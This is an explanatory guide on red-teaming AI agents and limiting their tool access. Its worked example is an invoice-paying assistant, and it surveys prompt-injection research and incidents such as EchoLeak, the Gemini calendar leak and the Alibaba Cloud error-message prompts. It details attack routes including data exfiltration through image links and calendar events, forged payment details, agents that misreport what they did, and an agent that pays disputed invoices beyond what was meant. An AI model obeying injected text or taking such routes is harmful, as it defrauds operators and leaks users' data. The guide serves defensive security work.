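# Securing AI agents: red-teaming them and controlling their access to tools and data

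## Why AI agents can be attacked through what they read

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system, and act on the results. A language model on its own only produces text, but the loop turns some of that text into actions. Companies now give agents work ranging from writing software to answering correspondence. People who secure agents attack them, with permission, to find weaknesses before others do, which is called red-teaming. They also control which tools and data the agents can reach. An agent reads text from many sources, and anyone who can write some of that text may be able to steer what the agent does. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection, and much of the work of securing agents concerns this weakness.

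### How an agent runs

Suppose a manufacturer gives its accounts department an assistant to handle invoices from suppliers. The assistant has separate tools for opening messages in the invoice mailbox, looking up suppliers in the company's records and sending payments. A clerk types a request to pay the invoice that arrived this morning from a supplier of steel fittings.

The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts the clerk's sentence into a longer text called the prompt. The prompt contains the standing instructions of the operator (here the manufacturer), a description of each tool with the arguments it takes, and then the clerk's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the outline holds for agents generally. Software turns the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an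 entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces more tokens, which software turns back into text. That text is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something outside the model and includes the name of a tool and its arguments.

In the accounts department, the model's first output is a call to the mailbox tool. The harness fetches the invoice, appends its text to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt. The model's next output is a call to look up the supplier's record, and the one after that is a call to the payment tool, specifying an amount and an account. After the payment tool returns a confirmation, the model writes a short message to the clerk and the loop stops.

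The model doesn't access the bank account directly. It writes requests that the harness carries out, so the harness is a natural place for checks. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the prompt keeps growing. The invoice is therefore still in the input two steps later, when the model writes the account number for the payment. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and their results accumulate in the prompt until the harness condenses them.

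### One sequence of tokens

The engineer who builds a prompt sees it as parts with different levels of authority. In OpenAI's interface, each item in the initial prompt has a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. Tool output has little authority under this scheme, and the model should use it as information but not follow instructions in it. However, a role records only where the harness put a piece of text. Codex, for example, gathers instructions from several sources and puts them under the user role, even though they aren't part of the message the user just typed.

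The model receives messages of every rank as a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library for language models, explains that a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". Software converts the labelled messages into one run of numbers, often adding control tokens that mark where each message begins and which role it has. According to Hugging Face, all models of this type then continue the sequence, whether or not they were trained for chat. Training can give a model a strong tendency to weigh the markers, but no mechanism compels it to. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the same point in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writing that "there is only ever 'next token'". The operator's rule about which accounts the assistant may pay, the clerk's request and the supplier's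 invoice all enter as one string, and any part of it can influence the payment request the model produces.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined the internal activations of several models to test whether training on role markers gives them a good enough boundary between roles in practice. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations which role's markers enclosed a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that the markers leave. The researchers then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the passages of model reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The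 figure was 83% with no markers, and 85% again when the entire conversation was inside user markers. In that last case, the same passages got only a 2% probability of being user text. The style of the writing affected the classification more than the markers did, which helps attackers because they can choose the style of a text even though they don't control the harness that adds the markers.

Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models, so the evidence is not limited to one conversation in one fairly small model. They also sorted 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data by how far the classifier had mistaken the planted text for text of another role. The attacks succeeded in 2% of cases at the lowest level of confusion and in 70% at the highest. This is a correlation, so it may have other causes. In another test, an agent had to summarise a webpage containing a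 plainly worded fake command. Most of the models complied in 0 to 2% of attempts, and gpt-oss-20b in 26%. Planted text that imitated a more trusted role raised the rate to between 56 and 70%. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had resisted the plain version because it resembled attacks from their training, not because they recognised where it came from. If so, a model's record against familiar attacks is a poor guide to how it will handle a new one.

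### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have seen a similar flaw in programs that use SQL, the language for querying databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and passes the visitor's text separately. The database engine keeps the two apart and treats the text as data whatever it contains, so the protection does not depend on anyone recognising an attack.

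Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for something similar in language models, with one field for instructions and others for named blocks of data that the model would treat differently. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already accepted separate fields for instruction and input, and that injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that such a separation looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture. Separate fields are of limited use if their contents end up in the single sequence that the model continues.

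David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it encourages experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. Engineers can train models to prioritize instructions, mark out the data in a prompt or try to detect hostile text, and he grants that these measures make a successful attack less likely. But they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He concludes that the flaw may never go away as SQL injection did, though this is a forecast based on how current models work, not a proof. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", in a post that Willison quotes in *Prompt injection*, his series on the subject. David C also worries that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after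 many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves, and better defaults spread only after a decade of breaches.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Preamble, a start-up in Pittsburgh, was the first to report the flaw, which it described privately to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". The flaw drew public attention that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text, followed instructions in the text instead. The next day, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, because in both cases a developer combines trusted and untrusted text and hopes the system will keep the two separate.

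Goodside's examples were of direct injection, where the person typing into an application supplies the hostile text and the victim is usually the application's operator. Within days of his post, strangers on Twitter were making a recruitment company's automated account publish sentences they chose.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, recognised that the attacker need not be the person typing. In indirect injection, the hostile text is in content that the agent reads while it works. The attacker may leave it on a webpage or in a code repository for a search to retrieve, or may email it to the victim. It can be invisible to a human reader, or part of an image. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built around GPT-4. They noted that the attacker needs no access to the victim's system, almost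 no knowledge of the model, and less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning required. In an example from David C, a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV can influence the software that scores it without having an account on the recruiter's system. The manufacturer's assistant is exposed in the same way, because it reads invoices written by suppliers or by anyone who can send a convincing imitation to the mailbox. Untrusted content is text like this, which someone other than the user or the operator could have written.

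A jailbreak is different from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak tries to defeat the safety filters built into the model itself, while prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, typically seeking an answer that the model's maker trained it to refuse, but is more often the victim in an indirect injection. Some sources define prompt injection more broadly. Ye and colleagues include jailbreaks in which the user's message imitates text of a higher rank, and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, extends direct injection to users who override a system's guardrails.

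A model can learn to refuse a request for weapon designs because its content shows that it is harmful. But a request to pay 4,000 euros into a particular account looks like the ordinary requests an accounts assistant receives all day. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it, and the model can't reliably determine that from the sequence of tokens.

### The confused deputy

The assistant can become what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. The steel supplier cannot order a payment from the manufacturer's bank account, but the assistant can. If text in an invoice changes the account number that the model writes into its payment request, the harness submits the request with the company's own credentials. The bank then receives a formally valid instruction, even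 though nobody has stolen a password.

Conventional software can often avoid this by checking whose authority each request carries. A language model has no dependable internal record of this to check, so David C calls such models "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers judging the worst case should assume the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. If that outcome is intolerable and nothing outside the model would prevent it, a language model may be a bad choice for the task.

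Human clerks can be confused too, and they sometimes pay forged invoices. Companies respond with procedures, such as requiring a second signature on large payments, rather than looking for a clerk who can't be deceived. David C recommends much the same for agents, prioritizing safeguards that limit the system's actions over attempts to keep hostile text away from the model.

### What an attacker gains, and failures without an attacker

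Many of the harms that Greshake and colleagues listed in 2023, such as fraudulent links and slanted summaries, required the user to believe something or click on it. An agent with tools can cause harm without the user doing either. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an email from an unknown sender leads a user's email agent to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Security engineers call this exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read. The agent already has a login, access to the data behind it, and standing permission to act without asking at each step, so the attacker doesn't have to obtain them. The agent also works fast enough that the accounts assistant could send several payments before the clerk had read its first reply.

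Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next, so a planted instruction can outlast the task in which it arrived. Greshake and colleagues warned that an email agent that both reads and sends messages could even pass such an instruction on to other people's agents, like a computer worm. They also noticed that an attacker may not have to spell out the details, since a model given only a goal can work out steps towards it. This observation, from informal trials with the models of early 2023, suggests that attacks on more capable agents may need less elaborate text, though those agents may also be better at resisting them.

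The damage a prompt injection can do depends heavily on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection that achieves little against an agent with narrow permissions could expose data or alter systems if the agent has free access to the file system and stored passwords.

Prompt injection is easily confused with two other problems: deliberate misuse by an agent's user, and an agent doing more than its user meant. In the first, a criminal might use his own agent to write thousands of forged invoices. The agent does what its user intends, so controls that protect users from injected text do not stop him, and the companies he targets and the supplier of his model must provide the defence. In the second, a clerk might ask an assistant to clear the backlog before the end of the month, and it pays several invoices that the company was disputing. A filter for injected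 instructions would not have prevented those payments, because the prompt contained no hostile text. A rule in the payment system that blocks disputed invoices would have prevented them, and would also have stopped an attacker who tried to have one of those invoices paid.

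## Listing what the agent reads, holds and can do

Securing an agent begins with a written list of what it can access. Security engineers call the result a threat model, which describes a system, who might attack it and how they could cause harm. Even a company that manages its passwords carefully needs one. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

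### Building a threat model

The first step is to describe the attacker. In *EchoLeak*, a study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, Reddy and Gujral (2025) set out what the attacker wants, what access he starts with, how the victim normally uses the agent, and which defences already exist. The manufacturer's attacker wants money or confidential data, and he can send email to the invoice address but has no login. A clerk asks the assistant to process invoices most mornings, and the mail system removes spam and infected attachments. Reddy and Gujral assumed that a plain email without malware would get past such filters, and the manufacturer should assume the same.

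Some agents face more than one kind of attacker. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant and simulated nine attacks on it, several of them by an ordinary customer. In one, a customer obtained another customer's data by changing the identifier in a request. Unit 42 lists only one remedy for that attack, scanning the tool for vulnerabilities, because the flaw was in the tool's access check and not in the model.

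The next step is to list every input whose text reaches the model and note who can write to it. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, recommends mapping the whole workflow as a set of nodes, including every data source, model, knowledge base and connected tool, before judging the risk of each. Each field of a form or screen should have its own line, because it is easy to overlook a search box when listing the inputs to a chatbot. In March 2026, researchers at Rein Security examined the shopping assistant of a large retailer they did not name. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, they found that the chat window had a filter to keep conversations on shopping, while the ordinary search field led to the same assistant with weaker filtering. They got in mainly through the search field and say they eventually ran their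 own code on the system behind the assistant. Rein has a commercial interest in such findings, and outsiders can't check a claim about an unnamed company.

A second list should cover the credentials and data stores that the agent can reach in practice, which may be more than its designers intended. The web reader in Unit 42's investment assistant was meant to fetch financial news, but it had unrestricted network access, so it could also open a private server on the internal network. Another tool ran Python code to draw charts, and that code could read any password files mistakenly left in a folder shared with it. Unit 42 built the assistant in two agent frameworks and found most of the weaknesses in both, so it attributes them to the way developers configure and connect tools.

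The third list contains every action, however minor, that changes something or sends data out. The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, quotes researchers at Praetorian who extracted an assistant's confidential instructions by having it encode them and write them into form fields. The researchers concluded that data may leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to, however tightly the developer has locked down the chat window.

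With the lists complete, the modeller traces routes from inputs to harmful actions. For each pairing of an action with an input that outsiders can write, the modeller asks whether the input could trigger the action or change its arguments, and which data the agent could pick up on the way. Any part of the prompt can influence any later output, so it is safest to assume that a route exists unless something outside the model blocks it. The modeller records in the threat model the harm at the end of each route and the points where a control could interrupt it. Anything an agent writes after reading untrusted content is also untrusted when an agent reads it back, so a route can run through a database and take weeks to complete. The modeller has to trace the routes again whenever a tool is added, because any existing input might trigger the new action.

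### The invoice assistant

The manufacturer's assistant reads suppliers' emails, opens PDF attachments, looks up suppliers' records, makes payments and sends email, mostly to suppliers who ask when their money will arrive. In the table, we assume that purchasing staff maintain the database from forms that suppliers fill in.

| List | Item | Who can write to it, or what it reaches | What an attacker could gain |
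|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Clerk's request | The clerk, who may paste in text from elsewhere | Little, unless the pasted text comes from an outsider |
| Input | Operator's instructions and tool descriptions | The manufacturer's developers and the companies that supply the tools | Influence over every task |
| Input | Emails to the invoice address | Anyone who knows the address | A place for instructions in the prompt |
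| Input | PDF attachments | Anyone who knows the address; a PDF can contain text that a clerk can't see | The same, plus a false amount or account number |
| Input | Supplier records | Purchasing staff, copying from suppliers' forms | Text that returns with every later lookup |
| Input | Tool results and error messages | The bank, the mail provider and, when a message bounces, the recipient's mail server | Text that arrives in the middle of a task |
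| Access | Invoice mailbox | Years of correspondence, including contracts and price lists | Commercial secrets |
| Access | Supplier database | Bank details and contacts for every supplier | Material for defrauding other companies |
| Access | Payment login | The company's account, up to the bank's daily limit | Money |
| Action | Pay an invoice | Any account, with a reference line that the payee can read | Money, and a narrow channel for data |
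| Action | Send an email | Any address, with attachments | Stolen documents, or fraud in the company's name |
| Action | Answer the clerk | The clerk's screen | A false assurance, or stolen data if the window loads images from the web |

Outsiders can write to four of the inputs, directly or through a form: emails, attachments, supplier records and some tool results. Pairing these with the three actions gives twelve routes to examine. The shortest runs from a PDF to the payment tool, when text in a forged invoice changes the account number. A longer one starts with an email that contains an instruction to look up other suppliers' bank details and send them to an outside address. In a third, a supplier puts an instruction in the notes field of a registration form, a member of staff copies it into the database, and it enters the prompt whenever the assistant looks up that supplier.

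Controls on one route may leave the others open. If the payment service accepted only account numbers from the supplier database, the forged PDF could no longer cause a payment to a new account, but the assistant could still email bank details to an outsider. The rule would also make the database a more attractive target, because anyone who could change an account number there could redirect every later payment to that supplier.

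### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a quick test for whether an agent is vulnerable to data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data. The attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content to fetch the private data and send it out.

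Willison lists seventeen products in which this attack appeared between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This protects customers who use a product without adding other tools, but not those who combine tools from different sources, which MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools) makes easy. Sometimes a single connection is enough for the attack. GitHub's own MCP server let an agent read public issues that anyone could file, open private code repositories and publish changes where an outsider could see them.

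The invoice assistant meets all three conditions. Removing its email tool would close only one route for leaking data, and Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless. Loading an image or showing the user a link can also send data out, and so could filling in the reference line of a payment.

A larger gap in the trifecta is that it covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers*. If the manufacturer blocked every way for data to leave, or gave the assistant no private data, the assistant would pass the trifecta test, but a forged invoice could still make it pay a criminal.

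### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers the forged invoice as well. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- it "can process untrustworthy inputs";
- it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data";
- it "can change state or communicate externally".

A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the earlier text is no longer in the model's input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires, at minimum, supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

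The name comes from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a policy for programmers who work on the browser behind Google Chrome. It warns against combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. A browser programmer can comply by using a memory-safe language, which rules out whole types of error. Language models have no equivalent, so the browser policy, applied strictly, would require an agent to give up either untrusted input or privilege. Meta's version is more permissive. It divides privilege into access and action, and allows an agent that reads untrusted input to keep one of them.

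Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, remove its access to anything sensitive, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Reading only mail from known suppliers would give the accounts department limited protection, because a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox writes from the correct address. An assistant without access to sensitive systems couldn't pay anyone. The manufacturer would therefore have to restrict payments and outgoing email, for example by requiring a clerk's approval.

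Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without sensitive access may write to and communicate with any system except those that matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection by counting any system where a change would do serious harm as "sensitive", so the developer has to identify those systems before applying the rule. The recruitment company whose Twitter account strangers manipulated in 2022 might have left that account out, thinking it harmless because it was public.

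An agent that can read untrusted text and sensitive data can cause harm even if it can't act. Meta excludes misinformation in an agent's answer from the rule because it considers this less serious. However, if a forged invoice leads the assistant to report that an account number matches the supplier's record, and the clerk therefore approves the payment, the company loses as much as if the assistant had paid directly. Meta recognises that designs that follow the rule can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. It also warns that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so the rule doesn't cover an assistant that pays disputed invoices to clear a backlog.

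Meta allows an agent to browse the internet and then open internal systems in the same session, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them. Any injected text is still in the prompt after the switch, so the agent must also lose the ability to alter those systems. Untrusted data can also carry over when a task is split between sessions. One session could copy an account number from an invoice into a payment queue, and a second could pay whatever is in the queue without ever opening an email. One possible fix is to filter data by who wrote it, as in Meta's example of an internal coding agent. In the accounts department, the queue would need to record that the number came from an outsider's PDF.

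### Recorded cases by entry, access and exit

Researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the email carrying the attack could come from any sender. Its instructions appeared to address the human recipient, so Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag them. The researchers also repeated the instructions under headings on common staff questions, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve the email. Copilot had access to the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and the attack could leak anything from these sources that was in the model's context.

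Copilot could not send email, but the injected text made it include in its answer an image whose web address contained the stolen data. The browser requested that address automatically, sending the data out. Copilot's filter for external links didn't catch links written in an alternative way. The browser could also load images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the user didn't have to click on anything, although they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. A threat model that listed Copilot's answers as harmless text would have omitted this route.

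Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. A single severity score is therefore a weak basis for deciding which routes to close first.

The Gemini case, from January 2026, had no obvious outgoing channel either. The Hacker News reports that researchers at Miggo Security put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation and sent it to the target. The instructions took effect only when the user asked Gemini, Google's assistant, an ordinary question about the day's meetings. Gemini then read the invitation along with the private entries, wrote a summary of the private meetings into a new event and gave the user a harmless answer. Under many companies'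 calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event. The agent sent no message, so anyone listing only the tools that contact the outside world would have missed calendar event creation as a way for data to leave. Google has since fixed the flaw.

In July 2026, Manifold Security published an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, that got in through a forged click rather than injected text. The agent starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was genuine (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click and have the agent read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, rising to critical if the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, because the agent would then read the data silently. The list of inputs should therefore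 include whatever can start a task, such as clicks, schedules and messages from other programs. To cover the whole attack path, the modeller would also list where the text goes after the agent reads it, including any browser window that another extension can read.

In the Alibaba Cloud case, the text came from a supplier that customers had reason to trust. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how, in December, a Chinese developer found that routine queries through the company's official command-line tool were returning errors with instructions for his AI agent to send back the computer's login name, its public network address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and operating instructions. The instructions arrived in an error message, the agent had access to whatever it could read on the developer's machine, and the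 data would go to an address named in the message.

The developer confirmed that the server had a valid Alibaba certificate and that the response appeared only when a request carried the tool's exact identifier. These checks suggest that the response came from the service itself, though he ran them on only one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result. Alibaba Cloud then acknowledged the prompts and promised to stop delivering such measures as prompts. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, but the developer had received the prompt in response to a single request. He supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The invoice assistant's table lists error messages from the bank and the mail provider as inputs because knowing who sent a message isn't enough reason for an agent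 to follow it.

### The OWASP list as a check for omissions

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list for agents in December 2025. According to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), hundreds of experts contributed and the entries respond to incidents. The list is most useful after the modeller has traced the routes, because its categories can reveal a missing line. The table below applies the categories to the invoice assistant, using the names given by Giskard (2025).

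| OWASP category | Where it arises in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Text in emails, PDFs, supplier records or error messages redirects the task |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The assistant emails confidential documents to an outsider |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Every clerk's request runs under the same company login |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone alters the payment tool or its description |
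| Unexpected Code Execution | The assistant can't run code, but the program that opens PDFs may have flaws |
| Memory & Context Poisoning | A planted note returns with each lookup of a supplier |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A supplier's own agent may be writing the emails |
| Cascading Failures | A wrong account number spreads to the ledger and to later payments |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades the clerk to approve a payment |
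| Rogue Agents | The assistant pays invoices that nobody asked it to pay |

Data theft through the email tool is a clear case of tool misuse. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that sends sensitive documents outside the company. The exercise also reveals two omissions from the first table. If all clerks share one login, a junior clerk may be able to have the assistant make payments that he couldn't make himself. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes this reuse of inherited access in its summary of identity and privilege abuse. The second omission is the ledger, where other programs may rely on the entries that the assistant's payments create. A single forged invoice could fall under several categories, so the number of categories that apply is a poor measure of how exposed an agent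 is.

### Evidence of criminal use

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the risks on the list "are not theoretical". Their first example, EchoLeak, was a working attack with no known victims. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case in which someone weaponised a prompt injection to extract data from a production system, but they report no evidence of exploitation outside the research. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* draws a similar conclusion about ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from a connected Gmail inbox to an outside address. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the case is not evidence of a campaign against the public.

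Security researchers also carried out the Gemini, Claude for Chrome and retail attacks. Alibaba Cloud's prompts, by contrast, reached a customer's agent during ordinary work, but the company described them as a security measure, and there is no evidence that it obtained any data.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that by August 2026 criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish that anyone has lost money or data to these tools.

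A lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, because these attacks can leave little for a victim to notice. In ShadowLeak, the service's own servers sent the request carrying the data, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have recorded nothing. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the user would have seen at most a broken image. The operator of a hosted service can more easily find traces, so Microsoft's statement about its customers carries some weight. A manufacturer whose assistant paid a forged invoice would probably find out only when the real supplier asked for payment, and might then record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

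## Planning and running a red-team test

The threat model for the invoice assistant lists twelve routes by which an outsider's text might cause harm, but it doesn't show which of them an attacker could use. To find out, a red team attacks a copy of the assistant. One successful attack proves that a route is open, but even many failed attacks don't prove that it is closed, because a better attacker might still get through. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve published defences, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their original tests. They conclude that a test is convincing when the testers try as hard as possible to break the system and fail.

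### The steps of a test

The tester first describes the harm at the end of each route as an event that a program or a colleague could check, such as a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier's record. The most useful outcomes to test are close to the agent's normal work, because neither the model nor a filter can easily distinguish them from legitimate steps. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, followed this principle in the scenarios for a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. In one, a marketing email contains instructions for a mail-sorting agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI's own test conversations include fraudulent payment instructions and attempts to turn off two-factor authentication.

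The tester then decides what the attacker controls and knows. The manufacturer's attacker can write all of an email and its PDF, but only the notes field of a supplier record. It is harder to judge whether he knows the assistant's instructions, tools and filters. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military ciphers in 1883, security engineers have generally assumed that the enemy knows how a system works, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. A real criminal may know less, so a test run this way can overstate his chances of success. But it finds weaknesses sooner, and a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once a former employee talks or an attacker works it out by trial and error.

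The attacks run on a test copy with the same model, instructions, harness and tool descriptions as the live assistant, but with different systems behind the tools. The payment tool writes to a ledger that moves no money, the email tool delivers to a server inside the test network, and the supplier database contains invented companies. The copy holds no live passwords or keys, since a successful attack could otherwise send real money to a stranger. Testing through live accounts can also get them suspended. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, but processing the emails cost $500 in model fees, and Google suspended his account because there were so many of them.

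An attack succeeds if the harmful action takes place, whatever the assistant writes about it. The assistant may write that it ignored a suspicious instruction after it has already requested the payment, or that it will make a payment it never requests, so testers use the test ledger to judge the result. Scores based on wording are also easy to exploit. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack one defence, they scored it by how likely the target was to produce a certain phrase. The attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised the score without revealing anything useful about the defence. They checked their attacks by hand to rule out such errors. Wording does matter when the reply itself does the harm. If the assistant falsely assures the clerk that an account number matches the supplier's record, for example, a person has to compare the reply with the record.

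The tester records every attempt, including the failures, which are needed to calculate a success rate. Each entry includes the planted text and its location, the versions of the model and the instructions, and the full sequence of tool calls with their results. The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the Arena attacked 271,588 times, submitted 67,634 of those attacks for judging and succeeded with 8,648, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The same text can also work once and fail the next time, because a model's output varies between runs. The tester therefore reruns each successful attack several times to see how reliably it works.

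After a fix, the tester replays the saved attacks, but this shows only that the fix stops texts the developers have already seen. The tester also needs new attacks from someone who knows what changed, since a filter that recognises the old wording may miss a paraphrase. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for the browser agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, in which an automated attacker looks for working exploits and OpenAI tries to patch them before criminals find them. Each retest should also include some ordinary invoices to check that the assistant still pays them, because an assistant that refused every payment would also stop every payment fraud.

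### Testing the whole application

A test that only sends hostile text straight to the model and reads its answers takes less work, but it would have missed three weaknesses in the software around the model: the image loading that EchoLeak used, the faulty access check in Unit 42's investment assistant, and the retailer's weakly filtered search field.

How the text reaches the model also affects the result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that one model failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat but on 3.77% of those that arrived through tools and external content. The figures come from different sets of attacks, so their ratio isn't exact. Still, the first figure alone would be a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads invoices from strangers.

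The surrounding software can also make an agent safer than its model. If the payment service refuses any account number that isn't in the supplier database, an attack may get the model to request a fraudulent payment and still fail. The tester should record both what the model requested and what the application carried out. If the model requested 300 fraudulent payments and the service refused them all, a log of completed payments would show no problem, but the company's safety would depend on one rule, and a later change to that rule could cost the company money.

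### Human testers and automated attackers

People or software can write the attacks. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop common to both. The attacker proposes some texts, scores each by what it makes the target do, selects the most promising and bases the next proposals on them. Someone attacking the invoice assistant might begin with ten versions of a forged notice about changed bank details. If two get the assistant to look up the payment tool's limits and the others have no effect, the next ten will be variations on those two.

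The methods differ mainly in how they generate proposals and in what they need to know about the target.

| Attacker | Access needed | Cost | Record in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | A way to submit text and watch what the agent does | Skilled time; prizes in a competition | As a group, broke all 29 scenarios in a direct comparison with search |
| Search | The agent's outputs, which a second model scores | Up to 800 queries for each scenario | Broke 69% of the same scenarios |
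| Reinforcement learning | Outputs and a score, sometimes with the target's word probabilities | Many trial sessions, plus training the attacking model | Starts badly and can improve quickly; tends to exploit mistakes in the scoring |
| Gradient methods | The model's internal weights | About 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens with one well-known method | Unreliable for text |

Gradient methods calculate how a small change to each token would affect the probability of the output the attacker wants. This works well against image classifiers, where an attacker can change a pixel slightly. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the method has to jump to the nearest real one, and a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend the other methods. A company that rents its model through an online service couldn't use gradients anyway, because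 it doesn't have the model's weights.

One search method uses a language model to invent attacks. The model receives earlier attempts with their results and writes new versions, and another model rates each result from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied collection of the best attack texts so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of the 800-query limit.

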